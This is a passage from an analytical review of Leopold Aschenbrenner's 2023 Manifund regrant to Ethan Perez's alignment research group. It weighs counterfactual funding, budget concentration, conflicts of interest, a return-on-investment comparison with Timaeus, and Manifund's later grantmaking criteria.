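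These grants support Aschenbrenner's judgement, because a funder that had already paid for Perez's work chose to pay for more. They also make it likely that Perez could have raised the money elsewhere, given time.

Soon afterwards, in January 2024, Open Philanthropy gave FAR $645,750 for the research expenses of several alignment projects by independent researchers, with Perez as their mentor. This is very close to what Aschenbrenner was funding. The date comes from *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)*, Open Philanthropy's page for a further $2.4 million for the same purpose.

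Without the second payment, the group would have run out of money around 5 December, four to eight weeks before the Open Philanthropy grant. Covering those weeks at the group's earlier spending rate of about $58,000 a month would have cost between $50,000 and $110,000, roughly a quarter to a half of what Aschenbrenner paid. This estimate is rough because the debate experiments would have raised the cost, the money may have arrived some time after the award, and Open Philanthropy may have had different projects in mind. Neither Perez nor Aschenbrenner mentioned an application to Open Philanthropy on the project page, so it is unclear whether they expected its help.

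If Open Philanthropy would have covered the same costs anyway, Aschenbrenner's money was still not wasted, because it left Open Philanthropy with more to spend on something else. The grant's impact would then depend on what Open Philanthropy did with the savings rather than on Aschenbrenner's knowledge of the field. Manifund told its 2025 regrantors that neither it nor its donors were keen on replacing Open Philanthropy's money in this way.

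AI companies were the other possible source of support. OpenAI gave free credits to the sycophancy and debate teams, and Perez's employer also sold access to models. But both teams still needed other funding, and Aschenbrenner had tried to get more credits from OpenAI before he paid again. Company support for outside researchers can also be unreliable. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, which argues for supporting the Long-Term Future Fund, gives OpenAI's Fast Grants as an example of a type of funding that is often short-lived.

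Companies have since contributed on a larger scale. The British government's AI Security Institute launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025 that has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It pays for computing as well as people, but it started nearly two years after Perez's group needed the money.

### One project for the whole budget

Aschenbrenner's choice took up a large part of Manifund's first year of grants:

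| 2023 total | Amount | Share that went to the Perez project |
|---|---|---|
| Large regrantors' pool | $1.4 million | 29% |
| Technical AI safety projects | $1.57 million | 25% |
| All Manifund grants | $2.012 million | 20% |

Manifund made grants to 54 projects that year. The Perez project received roughly 13 times the average for the other 53, which was about $30,000.

Putting so much into one project looks less extreme because the money supported four separate lines of research, and later a fifth. It came to about $36,000 for each of the eleven researchers. If debate had turned out to be useless, the sycophancy work would have been unaffected. But Perez supervised all the researchers, so misjudging him would have affected all of them.

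The bigger drawback was losing the chance to find someone new. In the summer and autumn of 2023, other Manifund regrantors gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, $2,500 to the interpretability website Neuronpedia and $25,000 to the independent researcher Joseph Bloom. Together with $143,200 for a research group called Timaeus, these grants total $177,900, less than either of Aschenbrenner's payments. Manifund (2026) counts all four among its best past grants. It picked them after seeing how they turned out, so the comparison is unfair to any single grant made in 2023. Still, it shows that Aschenbrenner could have made several smaller grants with the second $200,000 alone.

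Manifund's staff disagree about how much it matters when a regrantor concentrates their budget on a few projects. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review of past grants, Richardson argued that the programme works best when regrantors give smaller amounts to many projects, and that a large grant is more convincing when several regrantors contribute. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, added in the same post that putting the whole budget into a single bet is sometimes right. Chen also recalled regrantors playing a "game of chicken" over obviously good organisations, each hoping that someone else would pay. The Perez group avoided that problem because one person could cover the whole cost.

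### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI, Perez worked at Anthropic, and the grant paid partly for access to AI models. Perez said his projects needed OpenAI credits, so some of the money probably went to Aschenbrenner's employer. The project page has no breakdown of spending, so the amount is unknown.

Readers of the page can work out most of these connections. Aschenbrenner wrote that he was trying to get credits through OpenAI, and Perez mentioned possible collaborators from outside Anthropic. Neither named his employer on the page, although Perez's Manifund profile described him as a research scientist at Anthropic.

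Aschenbrenner's two comments include no statement about conflicts of interest, but this may only reflect how Manifund worked at the time. He gave his reasons in 2023 as ordinary comments, with no question about conflicts to answer. The form for his later Epoch AI grant on the site included a question about romantic, professional, financial, housemate and family relationships with the recipient.

Nothing on the page suggests that Aschenbrenner stood to gain from the grant. His attempt to get credits through OpenAI would, if anything, have reduced what the group spent there, and the person he funded worked for a competitor. Other regrantors had much closer ties to their recipients. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to a publishing project at his own organisation. Richardson thought that was a reasonable use of money but that such grants deserved extra scepticism.

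A broader objection is that charities should not pay for experiments that AI companies can afford to run. A commenter on the forum post *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut* would give very little charitable money to computing-based experiments, because companies already do many of them. The commenter also expected such experiments to fail, since results from today's models may not hold if AI abilities suddenly jump. The comment is about the general approach and does not mention Aschenbrenner's grant. He wanted more alignment research done outside the companies, which partly answers the objection, but that answer is less convincing with an Anthropic employee in charge.

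### What Manifund and the donor thought

In its review of 2023, Manifund gave the large regrantors 7 out of 10 and the small ones 8. Donor D had reviewed the programme in September and judged the grants somewhat better than expected. D was open to renewing the programme the next year, depending on other considerations.

Both verdicts cover all five large regrantors, so neither is much evidence about Aschenbrenner in particular. D's review also came before his second payment and before any of the five publications. Manifund chose the Perez project as one of three highlights from the large regrantors, but it explained the choice by quoting Aschenbrenner's reasons and did not assess the research. Its staff said they found it hard to judge decisions based on expertise they did not have.

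Their main complaint was that the large regrantors were too busy. These regrantors made fewer grants than the small ones and discussed them less. Aschenbrenner fits this description fairly well. He had a full-time job at OpenAI and funded a single recipient, who had come to him. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who started with a budget of the same size, made nine grants, and Manifund raised his budget to encourage him to find more.

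Aschenbrenner avoided the December rush by committing all his money in October. The staff thought the grants made during that rush were probably worse, or at least later, than they needed to be.

Without Aschenbrenner's second payment, the shared pool would have had another $200,000, and Manifund could probably have funded at least one of the two grants it rejected in December. He could hardly have known this in October.

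### The comparison with Timaeus

Timaeus is Manifund's favourite example of what regranting can do. It works on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. Four regrantors, led by Hubinger, gave Timaeus its first funding in 2023, a total of $143,200. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, said the money let the group start months earlier and probably helped it raise more.

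In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which had received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Manifund (2026) then asked what the original grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credited 20% of the $160 million to Timaeus and divided that by everything Timaeus had raised in 2023:

return = (0.20 × $160,000,000) / $599,700 ≈ 53

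On this basis, the regrantors' stake would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had distributed by then.

The calculation treats all the donations in a year as one funding round, and assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself in every round. Its value is then proportional to the amount it raised, so Manifund could compare the two amounts directly. But each new round reduces the share that earlier investors own. If Timaeus had sold 20% in a round each year from 2024 to 2026, the first investors would have kept 51% of their original share, and the return would have been about 27-fold.

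The 20% is also a guess. Manifund called it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Crediting Timaeus with half the money would raise the return to 133-fold, and crediting it with 5% would lower it to 13-fold. Whatever the share, the return measures how much a later funder was willing to pay, which may be a poor guide to whether the research makes AI safer.

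The same method gives a flattering result for Perez. Open Philanthropy's two later grants for projects he mentored come to about $3.05 million, 7.6 times the $400,100 that the group raised on Manifund. That ratio means little, because Open Philanthropy had been backing Perez since 2021 and other funders also supported the work in 2023. Timaeus is better evidence for regranting, mainly because Manifund's regrantors funded it first. Even so, Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding without them, so the clearest benefit in both cases was the time saved.

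### Manifund's later criteria

By 2025, Manifund had decided that good regrants are often "local, small & fast". A local grant is one the regrantor finds through their own network, for someone large funders have not already noticed. "Small" describes the recipient, who should have raised no more than about $1 million.

| Criterion | For the Perez project | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Perez told Aschenbrenner about the shortage directly | Open Philanthropy already knew Perez well |
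| Small | Most of the researchers were trainees | FAR, which handled the money, had received over $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Fast | The first payment came within days | The group had six weeks of money left before the second |

These standards came two years after the grant. When Manifund launched the program in 2023, it expected to be most useful to people seeking $1,000 to $200,000, so each payment was at the top of that range and the total was twice the maximum. In judging the grant's size, the trainees probably matter more than FAR's bank balance. Manifund said it preferred funding MATS researchers to funding MATS itself, because the researchers had less money and were less visible.

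Richardson did not list the Perez project as a good example or a poor fit. Richardson did list Aschenbrenner's later grant to Epoch AI as a poor fit, partly because it was large, came from one regrantor and went to an organisation that already had major funders. Chen listed those three features as warning signs, along with a very busy regrantor, but stressed that a grant can have them and still be good. The Perez project was also large and, apart from the $100 donation, depended on one regrantor. Richardson's other objections to the Epoch AI grant, that its description was too secretive and that a new benchmark might speed up AI development, do not apply to the Perez project.

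Manifund's 2026 list of its best past grants does not include the Perez project either. This is only mild evidence against the grant, because the staff asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank their regrants in hindsight and published only its first five choices and its eighth. The list does include $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made the grant less exciting to Manifund but did not keep it off the list.

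Manifund would like Aschenbrenner back as a regrantor. Its 2026 wish list, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, includes him among the investors. It also includes Perez, who has since become a regrantor, among the AI company employees. If Manifund raises $2 million, it hopes to offer each of them $50,000, an eighth of Aschenbrenner's 2023 budget.
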